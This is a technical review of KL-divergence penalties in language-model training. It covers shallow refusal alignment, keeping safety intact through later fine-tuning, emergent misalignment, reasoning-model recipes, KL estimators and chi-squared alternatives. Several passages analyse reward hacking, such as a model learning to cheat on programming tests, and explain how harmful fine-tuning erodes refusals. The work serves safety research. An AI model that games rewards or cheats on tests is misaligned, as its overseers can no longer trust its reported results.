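The silent teachers used most of their KL in the opening turns. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found a similar concentration in ordinary safety training. The paper compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models, which had no safety training. It measured the KL between each chat model's next-token predictions and its base model's at every token of harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. The KL was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

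These models had mainly learned how to begin their responses. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96% of its responses to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Starting the base model's response with one of five such phrases reduced the share of harmful responses from 69% to between 2% and 16%. The base model had already learned from ordinary writing that a text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one.

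Qi and colleagues explain why training stops there. People who write example responses don't write ones that start to comply with a request and then refuse. In RLHF, the reward depends on the model's own responses, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a bad opening, so it is rarely trained to recover from one. If a response gets past its opening without a refusal, the model then behaves much like its base version.

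This weakness barely affects the total KL. Suppose a base model starts to comply with a harmful request 70% of the time and refuses 30% of the time, and safety training raises refusals to 99.9%. If training changes only the opening, the reverse KL is 1.195 nats. If training also teaches the model to recover after it starts to comply, that adds 5 nats on those responses. Only one response in 1,000 begins that way, so the total rises to just 1.200 nats. Qi and colleagues could see the difference in how models continue harmful texts only because they supplied those texts themselves.

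The team then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples that begin with a harmful answer and turn into a refusal. This raised the KL from the base model at later tokens and made the model considerably harder to misuse, while its win rate on a general helpfulness test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Here the model became safer as its KL from the reference grew, because the reference was the unsafe model. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a newer method that trains models to reason about safety. The KL from the base model stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts and very low on general ones.

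Token position also matters in later fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on harmful examples, its predictions for the first few tokens changed most. They therefore designed a training loss that strongly limits how far the model's predictions move from the original's over the first five tokens, and only weakly limits this afterwards. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which answered 1.5% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. All figures are percentages or scores out of 100.

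| New task | Harmful responses, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful responses, first tokens constrained | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising dialogues | 23.4 | 3.2 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Writing SQL queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.3 | 2.0 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The constraint protected safety with little loss of performance on two of the tasks, but it removed about a quarter of the gain on mathematics. Gemma needed less protection, since ordinary fine-tuning on these tasks raised its rate of harmful responses by at most about one percentage point. A developer who wants to preserve refusals should evidently care more about a nat of KL at the first token than at the hundredth, but the usual KL penalty weights both equally.

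### Later fine-tuning as movement inside a KL ball

Developers often release a model that others then fine-tune without any such constraint. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, try to prepare the model in advance. They treat later fine-tuning as a move from the released policy π to some policy Q within a KL ball around it, and train π so that even the worst Q in the ball earns a high reward:

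maximise over π: min E_Q[r] − β KL(π || π_ref), where the minimum is over all Q with KL(Q || π) ≤ ρ

The worst Q has a familiar form. It multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(−r/λ), which is the formula for the best penalised policy with the sign of the reward reversed. The constant λ depends on the radius ρ. Substituting this Q and treating λ as a setting to tune replaces the average reward with

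−λ log E_π[exp(−r/λ)]

This quantity drops sharply if the policy has a few very bad responses. Take two policies with an average safety score of 0.9. One always scores 0.9, while the other scores 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. At λ = 0.2, the quantity is 0.90 for the first and 0.45 for the second. Fine-tuning can greatly reduce the second policy's average safety by making its existing bad responses more common. The resulting method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), is a modified form of GRPO.

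To choose the radius, Sabbaghi and colleagues gave several models safety training and then fine-tuned them on GSM8K with a range of settings. Safety and helpfulness both fell as the KL from the safety-trained model grew. Most runs stayed below 0.3 nats per token, and helpfulness nearly collapsed near that level. In a wider set of 48 fine-tuning settings for one model, most runs ended between 0.02 and 0.3. KL therefore ranked fine-tuned versions of one model by damage reasonably well.

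However, these figures do not fit the theory, which defines ρ as the KL of whole responses. For a 200-token response, 0.02 to 0.3 nats per token is 4 to 60 nats. The paper's approximate formula for the best λ is σ/√(2ρ), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward, about 0.07 here. The chosen λ of 0.2 therefore corresponds to a ρ of about 0.06 nats per response. The proof does not cover the fine-tuned models, so the case for FRPO rests on its experimental results.

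In the main test, the team trained Mistral-v0.1-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, using either FRPO or ordinary GRPO. They tuned both methods so that the trained models had a KL of about 0.1 nats per token from the starting model. They then fine-tuned these models on GSM8K for one pass through the data, with no protection. Afterwards, the FRPO models refused more harmful requests, and their responses scored as less harmful on a second test. The advantage was larger for Mistral, although FRPO only slowed that model's loss of safety.

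The FRPO models stayed safer while learning about as much from fine-tuning as the GRPO models. Fine-tuning raised the GSM8K score of the FRPO-trained Mistral model from 48.7% to 56.2%, and that of the GRPO-trained one from 48.4% to 55.5%. Scores on general knowledge, instruction following and programming were also similar. FRPO was not the best defence in every comparison. A Llama model that had unlearned unsafe responses kept more of its safety under GSM8K fine-tuning than the FRPO version of Qwen did.

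How far a model can move from the reference, in KL, before it becomes unsafe depends on how it was trained. When fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the GRPO models had a higher safety reward than the models they were compared with at small KL but a lower one at larger KL, so the same KL limit would not mean the same level of safety for both.

Repeated fine-tuning also weakens any guarantee. *MMLA* (2026) proves that if each update i has a KL of at most κ_i from the model before it, the total variation between the original and final models is at most the sum of the terms √(κ_i/2). Under this bound, one update of 0.01 nats can change the probability of a behaviour by at most 7 percentage points, and ten such updates can change it by at most 71.

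### When the reward has nothing to do with safety

A large KL can also leave safety unchanged. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, study this for RLVR with a KL penalty. They group responses by the path they take, and let g be the probability that a path earns the reward and s the probability that it is safe. Under the best penalised policy, the change in the rate of safe responses is

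Cov(s, w) / E[w], where w = exp(g/β)

with the covariance and the average taken under the reference policy. If success and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change, however small β is and however far the policy moves. On a harmful request that can never earn a mathematics reward, w is the same for every response, so the ideal policy answers exactly as before. Any change there comes from the way a network generalises, which the formula leaves out.

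Cho and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models before and after training on mathematics or programming, using five sets of harmful prompts. On average, SFT raised the rate of harmful responses by 25 percentage points, while RLVR lowered it by 3, largely because one mathematics model started at 62.6% and improved a great deal. But on the largest set, with 1,000 prompts, the rate for the 32-billion-parameter model rose from 9.9% to 15.7% after RLVR. Two SFT versions of that model reached 27.5% and 50.3%. The RLVR and SFT models learned from different data, so the training method may not explain the whole gap between them.

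### KL penalties against emergent misalignment

The best evidence for a KL penalty as a safety measure comes from work on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested ways for a company to prevent this when it lets customers fine-tune its models.

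They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. The KL penalty compared the model with its original version on the same examples. A judge model then rated answers to 24 general questions to measure broad misalignment, and answers to new questions on the training subject to measure narrow misalignment.

With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, broad misalignment fell by 90% to 92% for all four datasets. On the medical data, the share of misaligned answers to general questions fell from 19.75% to 1.58%. In a model with 32 billion parameters, misalignment fell by 86% to 100%. The penalty also made the answers more coherent.

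Narrow misalignment also fell, but by less, between 31% and 62% in the smaller model. Kaczér and colleagues count this reduction as a drawback, because a customer may have a legitimate reason to train unusual behaviour within one subject. The table shows how the trade-off changes with the coefficient, in percentages of misaligned answers.

| Penalty coefficient | Code, broad | Code, narrow | Medical, broad | Medical, narrow |
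|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.01 | 51.60 | 19.75 | 51.73 |
| 0.01 | 1.08 | 52.50 | 15.38 | 53.43 |
| 0.03 | 0.54 | 50.23 | 10.25 | 52.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 25.69 | 1.58 | 35.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 7.46 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.04 | 5.68 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

For insecure code, a KL penalty coefficient of 0.03 removed 87% of the broad misalignment and left the narrow behaviour almost intact. For medical advice, the same coefficient removed only about half of the broad misalignment. In both cases the broad effect disappeared before the narrow one, so the penalty did more than slow down all learning. It worked even though it measured KL only on the narrow training data, where KL had been an unreliable predictor of forgetting. These results compare penalty coefficients, so they do not show how closely misalignment follows the KL that a model reaches. Each figure comes from a single training run.

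The KL penalty's effect on harmless tasks varied widely. Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic task in which symbols such as those for addition and multiplication swap meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped symbols. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before training. The original model assigns extremely low probability to the required answers, so learning them requires a large KL divergence. The penalty did not hurt performance on questions in Faroese, a language the model had rarely seen, where it scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without.

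RL on GSM8K fell between these extremes. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66.3% to 90.7% without a penalty and to 87.7% with a coefficient of 0.1. At 0.3 it reached only 78.3%, and at 1.0 it ended at 61.3%, below where it started.

Mixing in a little general instruction data often gave a better trade-off than the KL penalty. Kaczér and colleagues added 5% of this data, excluding refusals and choosing examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did. In the smaller model, this reduced broad misalignment by 94% on average and preserved the narrow behaviour, but more answers were incoherent than with the KL penalty. In the larger model, the KL penalty left less broad misalignment on the medical and security data, while the added examples left less on the legal data.

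The protection may not last if training continues without the penalty. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues (2026) in which the misalignment spread again after a short period of such training. A company can keep the penalty in place when it runs the fine-tuning itself, but it can't enforce the penalty when others fine-tune a model whose weights it has released.

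## Reasoning models trained without a KL penalty

Since 2025, many developers have trained reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, without a KL penalty. This provides a natural experiment on what the penalty does, but an imperfect one, because developers often changed other parts of the method at the same time and reported far more about mathematics scores than about abilities the models might have lost.

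### Recipes with and without the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a recipe that several later projects copied. It trains the base model Qwen2.5-32B using a modified form of GRPO with no KL term. *DAPO* argues that RLHF is meant to change a model's behaviour without moving it far from its starting point, whereas a model that learns long chains of thought moves far anyway, but it gives no KL measurements to support this. The recipe also replaces the reward model with a rule that checks the final answer, so it doesn't need a penalty to keep the policy where a reward model's scores are valid.

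The recipe scored 50% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 30% for ordinary GRPO. The paper adds five other changes one at a time to show how much each contributes to the gain, but it never tests removing the KL penalty on its own, so the 20-point difference is not evidence about KL.

*QwenLong-L1* (2025) removed the KL penalty to encourage exploration, and *UloRL* (2025) removed it following DAPO. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model, lists five more projects that left it out: Open-Reasoner-Zero, Dr. GRPO, SRPO, MiMo and Skywork-OR1. Two others, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, kept it and also reported substantial improvements.

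The evidence on Alibaba's Qwen3 models is less clear. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) present GSPO, the algorithm used to train these models, using formulas with no KL term. They say they left the term out for brevity because it was not their focus, so the formulas do not show whether the training used a KL penalty.

In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers kept a very weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.0001, when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science, puzzles and instruction following. They argue that dropping the penalty mostly suits base models, whereas their starting model could already write coherent chains of thought. They found that a small penalty kept training stable and stopped the model's output from becoming too uniform. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) also keeps a KL term, in a single stage of RL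 that combines reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences. DeepSeek found that the best strength varies by subject, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none can work better.

Even without a KL penalty, PPO, GRPO and similar algorithms restrain training by clipping each update, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far from its value when the model generated the current batch. This limits how quickly the model changes, but not how much it changes in total. DAPO sets the upper limit at a 28% increase per batch, so a token's probability could rise from 1% to 90% in 19 batches. GSPO instead clips whole responses, at an average factor of 1.0004 per token. For a response of 10,000 tokens, that allows a log-ratio of 4 nats in a single batch.

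### Moving the reference

A fixed reference can limit progress in a long training run. The NVIDIA team observed that the KL term increasingly dominated the loss, leaving less room for useful updates. When validation scores fell or levelled off, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimizer. After the first reset, scores kept improving with no other change to the set-up, though restarting the optimizer may have contributed.

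*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) refreshes the reference policy at regular intervals for another reason, which is to keep the policy from changing too quickly. The reward favours short reasoning, and a policy that changes too quickly may learn to stop early and lose the ability to reason. The KL penalty slows the change between refreshes but does not fix where the policy ends up.

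Resetting the reference loosens the penalty, as the calibration example with a moving reference showed. If every round reaches its optimum, i rounds have the same effect as one round with a coefficient of β/i and the original reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that in RLHF, lowering the coefficient to β/i in round i worked better than a fixed β, but not as well as resetting the reference. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was accurate in the previous round. If so, staying close to a recent policy that works helps more than staying close to the original one.

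### Direct comparisons

In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), the team trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a KL coefficient of 0.001, then continued from the same checkpoint with either that coefficient or none. With the penalty, KL quickly fell towards zero and the AIME 2024 score stopped improving, so the team dropped the penalty for its released models. The starting model could already reason, which counts against NVIDIA's view that dropping the penalty mainly suits base models. But the coefficient was ten times NVIDIA's, so a weaker penalty with resets might have avoided the problem.

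In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with KL coefficients from 0.05 to 1, and Qwen3-4B on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs. When the models learned only from fresh responses, weaker penalties gave higher scores, and the programming task went best with no penalty.

The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, which saves time by letting a model learn from responses that its older versions wrote. These runs became unstable without a penalty, and a coefficient of 0.005 stabilised them if the team implemented the penalty suitably. This benefit is about whether training works at all, and we can learn little from it about what a successfully trained model has lost.

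A stronger penalty did not help the models retain abilities in these experiments. It lowered scores on college physics, chemistry and biology questions as well as on mathematics. The science questions also reward better reasoning, so the scores may reflect how well the new skill transferred more than how much old knowledge survived. Tests of older abilities had mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that removing the penalty from GRPO usually made little difference to forgetting, but in the *CARE-RFT* experiments, removing it harmed calibration.

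DAPO claims that reasoning models move far from their starting point, while Shenfeld and colleagues measured low KL in RL without a penalty. Both could be right, because the same KL per token adds up to far more over a long chain of thought than over a short answer.

### Recording KL without penalising it

A developer can drop the penalty and still measure KL. The penalty requires the reference model's probabilities for every training response, but measurement only requires periodically running a sample of responses through a saved copy of the reference, and the developer can choose the prompts. If training resets the reference, the developer also needs a copy of the original model to measure the total drift.

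The recorded number is an estimate, because nobody can sum over every possible response. For a token sampled from the policy, let r = π_ref/π, the reference's probability for that token divided by the policy's. Three common estimates are

k1 = −log r

k2 = (log r)²/2

k3 = r − 1 − log r

Suppose the reference gives two tokens, A and B, equal probability, and training raises A to 80%. The exact reverse KL is 0.193 nats.

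| Quantity | If the sampled token is A | If it is B | Average over the policy's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.625 | 2.5 | 1 |
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 |

The estimators k1 and k3 are right on average, while k2 is slightly too low. Single values of k1 vary more than those of k3 and, unlike them, can be negative. Yao and colleagues note that OpenAI used k1 for InstructGPT and DeepSeek used k3 for DeepSeekMath.

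k3 loses its advantage when the policy has almost stopped producing an answer. Suppose training cuts B to 0.1%, so that the exact KL is 0.685 nats. About 90% of 100-token samples contain no B, and in those samples k1 averages 0.692 and k3 only 0.193. The rest of k3's average comes from the rare B tokens, where k3 is about 493. A developer relying on k3 would therefore usually see less than a third of the true KL when the model had nearly stopped producing B. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) warns more generally that k3 can become very unreliable when two distributions differ greatly.

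### Why a good estimate can give the wrong gradient

Developers also use these estimates to apply the penalty. GRPO adds k3 to the training loss and lets software differentiate it automatically. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, explain why this can go wrong. KL is an average over the policy's own samples, so changing the policy changes both the estimate for each sample and how often each sample occurs. The full gradient has a term for each effect:

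∇KL = E[∇k] + E[k ∇ log π]

Differentiating the estimate gives only the first term. For k1, that term is E[∇ log π], which is always zero and does not involve the reference, so a k1 penalty only adds noise even though k1 is an unbiased estimate of KL. For k3, the first term is the gradient of the forward KL at that token, as GX-Chen and colleagues also noted. Only k2 gives the correct gradient of the reverse KL, although it is the only biased estimate of the three.

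If the model in the example has one adjustable number, the log-odds of A over B, then the correct gradient with A at 80% is 0.222. The average gradients from using k1, k2 and k3 as losses are 0, 0.222 and 0.300. With A at 99.9%, the correct gradient is 0.007, but k3 gives 0.499, almost all of it from the one token in 1,000 that is B. DeepSeek reports that such outsized updates made training noisy and unstable.

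DeepSeek corrects this by multiplying k3 by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. The gradient then also includes the effect of changing how often the token occurs. On fresh samples, its two terms are (1 − r)∇ log π and (r − 1 − log r)∇ log π, which add up to −log r ∇ log π, the correct gradient for that token.

The older method, which subtracts k1 from the reward, also works. RL multiplies each reward by ∇ log π, which supplies the second term of the full gradient. The first term is zero for k1. Liu and colleagues prove that, on fresh samples, subtracting k1 from the reward is equivalent to using k2 as a loss.

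The problem with k3 gets worse if a method applies it to a whole response at once. If a response is 20 nats less likely under the trained model than under the reference, r is about 485 million. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) studies models that do not generate text strictly from left to right, and therefore compares whole sequences. On Sudoku puzzles, training was stable with k2 but not with k3.

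### What the estimators did in training

Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3 both in the reward and in the loss.

| Implementation | Average gradient | Training on fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct for reverse KL | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

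Of the two stable methods, using k1 in the reward gave better results than using k3 in the loss. With a coefficient of 0.05, the relative gains for Qwen2.5-7B were 6% on mathematics and 19% on the college science questions. For Llama, they were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science.

Shah and colleagues tracked forward KL in the Qwen model on mathematics and biology prompts and found that it stayed lower with k3 in the loss than with k1 in the reward, although the model trained with k1 had better scores. A developer who chose the model with the smaller forward KL would have picked the worse one. Part of k1's advantage could be that the same coefficient restrains the model less when k1 is in the reward, since weaker penalties generally did better in these experiments. Shah and colleagues say that their measurements do not explain the difference.

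Using k1 in the loss was also useless as a penalty in other experiments. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with it, and the results were almost indistinguishable from training with no penalty, even at a coefficient of 0.5. With k2 or k3 in the loss, the reward rose less, and k2 kept the model closer to the reference.

The choice between gradients matters more as the policy moves away from the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics and found that penalties based on the correct gradient and on the k3 gradient produced similar curves of reward against KL. They then used each gradient to train the small model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model that initially behaved very differently. The correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, while the k3 gradient reduced it only slightly.

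These findings make the Skywork result harder to interpret, because the Skywork team used k3 in the loss as its penalty. In theory, a coefficient of 0.001 should hardly matter. Going from solving a problem 10% of the time to always solving it takes as little as 2.3 nats, which would reduce the reward by 0.0023 points, compared with a gain of 0.9. The stall probably came from the training dynamics, possibly because k3 pulls too hard on tokens that have become rare. The team compared k3 only with no penalty, so its result does not show that every KL penalty of that strength would stop progress.

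### Does KL restrain plans or only wording?

Contributors to online AI safety forums have debated how much protection comes from staying close to a model known to be good. The game-playing systems of the 2010s often found high-scoring strategies that nobody intended. One hopeful argument is that language models seemed to do this less, perhaps because modern RL makes small changes to a policy that began by imitating people. On this view, such a model would rarely try an extreme strategy unless similar ones had already worked. Its proponents concede that this only lowers the risk, and that developers want to limit changes in outcomes, which can be large even when action probabilities change little.

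The opposing view is that a KL penalty mainly affects individual sentences. It prevents gibberish and keeps the text natural but barely constrains a model's plans, so a model could still write pages of elegant reasoning that lead naturally to cheating on the task.

The arithmetic supports this view for the weak penalties used in reasoning models. Suppose the reference policy cheats on a programming test once in 1,000 attempts. A policy that always cheats but otherwise writes as the reference would has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats. A policy that always produces the high-scoring gibberish that Kwa and colleagues found would have a KL divergence of about 1,340 nats. With a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty subtracts 0.007 points of reward for the cheating and 1.34 points for the gibberish. If passing the test earns 1 point, the penalty exceeds the reward for gibberish but barely reduces the reward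 for cheating.

GRPO's usual penalty, the k3 estimator, is even weaker against new behaviour. Suppose a token that commits the model to cheating has become 1,000 times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The correct KL gradient lowers its probability with a weight of log 1,000, or about 6.9. With k3 in the loss, the weight is 1 − r, where r is the token's reference probability divided by its current probability, so the weight is always below 1.

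Clipping offers little protection once cheating is rewarded. It slows the spread of a successful strategy but doesn't stop it, because each new batch starts from where the last one ended. The hopeful argument therefore depends on the strategy never appearing in training, but one that the reference model uses once in 1,000 attempts will soon appear.

A KL penalty can affect more than wording, however. In the experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, a coefficient of 0.1 removed about 90% of broad misalignment, which changed the advice the models gave and not just its phrasing. In theory, a penalty that strong also limits how common rare plans can become. With a reward of 0 or 1, a plan that the reference follows once in a million attempts could rise to only about 2% of attempts. The same limit applies to correct solutions that the reference rarely finds, which may have happened in the MathIR task.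 Kinds of cheating that are more common in the reference could still become dominant, and in the experiments with judge models described earlier, coefficients up to 0.1 did little to reduce reward hacking.

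## Replacing KL: other distances and what they bound

A weak KL penalty barely discourages a plan to cheat, because KL uses only the logarithm of the density ratio between the policy and the reference. Several proposed replacements use the ratio itself or cap it. Others compare the situations an agent reaches or the meanings of the words it picks, and at least one measures activity inside the network instead of the output.

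### Chi-squared divergence

Write w for the density ratio π/π_ref. Chi-squared divergence averages the squared difference between w and 1 over the reference policy's responses:

χ²(π || π_ref) = E_ref[(w − 1)²] = E_π[w] − 1

Multiplying out the square gives the second form. Chi-squared is therefore 1 less than the average density ratio over the trained model's responses, whereas KL is the average logarithm of that ratio.

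Chi-squared limits how far training can move the average of almost anything. Take any quantity g that varies between responses, such as length, true reward or the reward model's error, and let μ be its average under the reference policy. Since w averages 1 under the reference,

E_π[g] − μ = E_ref[(w − 1)(g − μ)]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. This gives

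|E_π[g] − μ| ≤ √(χ² Var_ref(g))

where Var_ref(g) is the variance of g under the reference. A chi-squared of 1 thus limits the change in any average to one standard deviation. The square-root law for KL requires thin tails, but this bound requires only a finite variance.

The power-law example, where policies gained 15 points of reward at almost no KL, shows the difference. Those policies raised the probability of rewards above a threshold t from t⁻³ to 10/t. Squaring the new probability and dividing by the old one gives a chi-squared of about 100t. As t rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000, KL shrinks from 0.02 to 0.0003 nats, while chi-squared grows from 10⁶ to 10⁸. The variance of the reward in this example is 0.75, so raising the average reward by 15 points requires a chi-squared of at least 300.

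Chi-squared no longer gives this protection when the reward has infinite variance. If the tail is x^(−1.5) instead of x⁻³, the same construction raises the average reward by about 30 points, but its chi-squared is only 0.1 at a threshold of one million and falls towards zero as the threshold rises.

For a single behaviour with reference probability q, the variance is q(1 − q), and some policy reaches the bound exactly. At a chi-squared of 0.1, a one-in-a-million behaviour can rise to about 0.03% of responses. At a KL of 0.1 nats, it can rise to 1.2%, and a policy with that increase has a chi-squared of about 140.

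Chi-squared controls rare events more strictly, but it is never less than e^KL − 1, so a policy 10 nats from the reference has a chi-squared of at least 22,000. The bound then allows an average to move by 148 standard deviations, compared with 4.5 under the square-root law for thin-tailed quantities. A long answer easily reaches 10 nats, so a chi-squared guarantee over the whole answer is usually too loose to be useful.

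Chi-squared also does not distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. Opening every response with a polite phrase that the reference policy used once in 1,000 responses gives a chi-squared of 999, about seven times the value for raising the one-in-a-million behaviour to 1.2%.

Chi-squared is also hard to estimate from samples. In the power-law example with a threshold of 10,000, nearly all of the chi-squared comes from the one response in 1,000 that has a density ratio of a billion. A developer who sampled 100 responses would have about a 90% chance of seeing no such response and estimating chi-squared at about zero.

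### Reward-model error under a new policy

The bound is most useful when g is the error of the reward model. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove that

average error under the new policy ≤ √(1 + χ²) × ε

where ε is the root-mean-square error on the distribution that supplied the reward model's training data. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, a chi-squared of 3 allows an average error of 0.2. At 99 the limit is 1, which is no limit at all. Their chi-squared covers prompts as well as responses, so the error can also grow when users ask different questions from those in the preference data.

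The same paper analyses the common practice of clipping each sampled response's log-ratio in the KL penalty, which stops a few extreme values from destabilising training. Clipping makes the estimate of the penalty less noisy but adds a bias that more data cannot remove. It also caps the large ratios on which chi-squared depends. With a limit of 10 on the log-ratio, a response that is a billion times as likely as before counts the same as one that is 22,000 times as likely.

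*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) turns a bound of this kind into a training method called χPO. It changes one line of DPO, replacing the implicit reward log w with w + log w. This amounts to penalising chi-squared (defined in the paper with an extra factor of ½) and KL together. The method includes KL because, under chi-squared alone, the best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the algebra behind DPO then fails.

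If rewards span a range R, the best policy under the combined penalty makes no response more than 1 + R/β times as likely as the reference policy does. Under KL alone, the limit is e^(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits are 21 and about 485 million.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the consequence with four possible responses and n preference comparisons. An ordinary response has a reference probability of one half and a true reward of 0.5. If n is 1,000, two rare responses each have a reference probability of 1 in 2,000. One has a true reward of 1 and the other has a true reward of 0. The fourth response has the remaining probability and a true reward of 0. There is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the comparisons, and the reward model may then mistake the worthless rare response for the good one.

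If it does, the best KL-penalised policy at β = 0.05 gives the worthless response 96% of the time. With the combined penalty, the best policy gives the worthless response only 0.5% of the time and the ordinary response 99.4% of the time. A larger β helps the KL penalty here, but even at the best β, the policy gives the ordinary response only 94% of the time.

Huang and colleagues prove that χPO competes with any policy that the preference data cover well. Its shortfall in true reward against such a policy is at most proportional to √(C/n), where C is one plus that policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference and n is the number of preference comparisons. The comparable guarantee for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy the network could represent. But the constant in χPO's bound is large because it contains e^(2R), which is about 22,000 when rewards span 5 points. The best β also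 depends on quantities that a developer does not know.

They tested χPO on summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and three random seeds. GPT-4o compared the summaries with a baseline. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Penalty coefficient β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
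| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

With the usual settings (top row), DPO and χPO performed nearly equally well. χPO did better with bad settings, although it too declined after four passes at the higher β. At the same β, χPO also stayed much closer to the reference in KL, but so would a DPO run with a stronger penalty or an earlier stop. The experiment therefore does not show that chi-squared protects better than KL at an equal distance from the reference.

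### Does theory favour one divergence?

KL and chi-squared both belong to a family called f-divergences, which average some function of the density ratio over the reference policy's responses:

D_f(π || π_ref) = E_ref[f(w)]

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing w log w gives reverse KL, −log w gives forward KL and (w − 1)² gives chi-squared. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, study the whole family at once. If f has a suitable derivative f′, the best penalised policy is

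π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) (f′)⁻¹(η(r(x, y) − λ(x)))

where η is 1/β and λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The inverse of f′ determines how steeply probability rises with reward. For reverse KL it is an exponential, and for the mixture of chi-squared and KL it is close to a straight line at high rewards. Plain chi-squared and total variation fall outside the theorem, because their derivatives remain finite at w = 0 and the best policy can drop responses altogether.

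Wu and colleagues then consider online training, where people keep comparing new responses. Their first algorithm adds a bonus to uncertain rewards so that the policy explores. Its total shortfall over T rounds grows only in proportion to log T. The bonus takes a lot of computation, so they also propose a second algorithm without it. The second algorithm's shortfall after T rounds shrinks like 1/T.

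These rates are the same for every f the theorem covers, and only the constants differ. The theorem measures how far a policy falls short on true reward minus the penalty, so the standard of success differs for each divergence. It gives no reason to think that one divergence would leave a model with more true reward, knowledge or calibration than another. It also assumes a steady supply of new comparisons, which can correct the reward model as the policy changes. χPO was designed for developers who have only a fixed set of comparisons.

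### Caps on the density ratio

A stricter rule than limiting the average density ratio is to limit every one of them. If no response becomes more than M times as likely, then for any cost c that is never negative,

E_π[c] = E_ref[w c] ≤ M E_ref[c]

The proof only replaces w with its largest possible value. It assumes nothing about the tails except that the average cost is finite, and the developer doesn't have to know what the cost is. Suppose the reference policy causes a million-dollar loss once in a billion responses, an average of a tenth of a cent per response. If w is capped at 1,000, the new policy's average loss cannot exceed one dollar per response.

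A cap also limits the other measures, since

KL ≤ log(1 + χ²) ≤ log M

The reverse does not hold. In the power-law example, the policy at 0.02 nats made some responses a billion times as likely.

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) bases an agent design on this idea. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the actions of a trusted base policy by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities, rather than searching for the best action. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so the average hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base policy.

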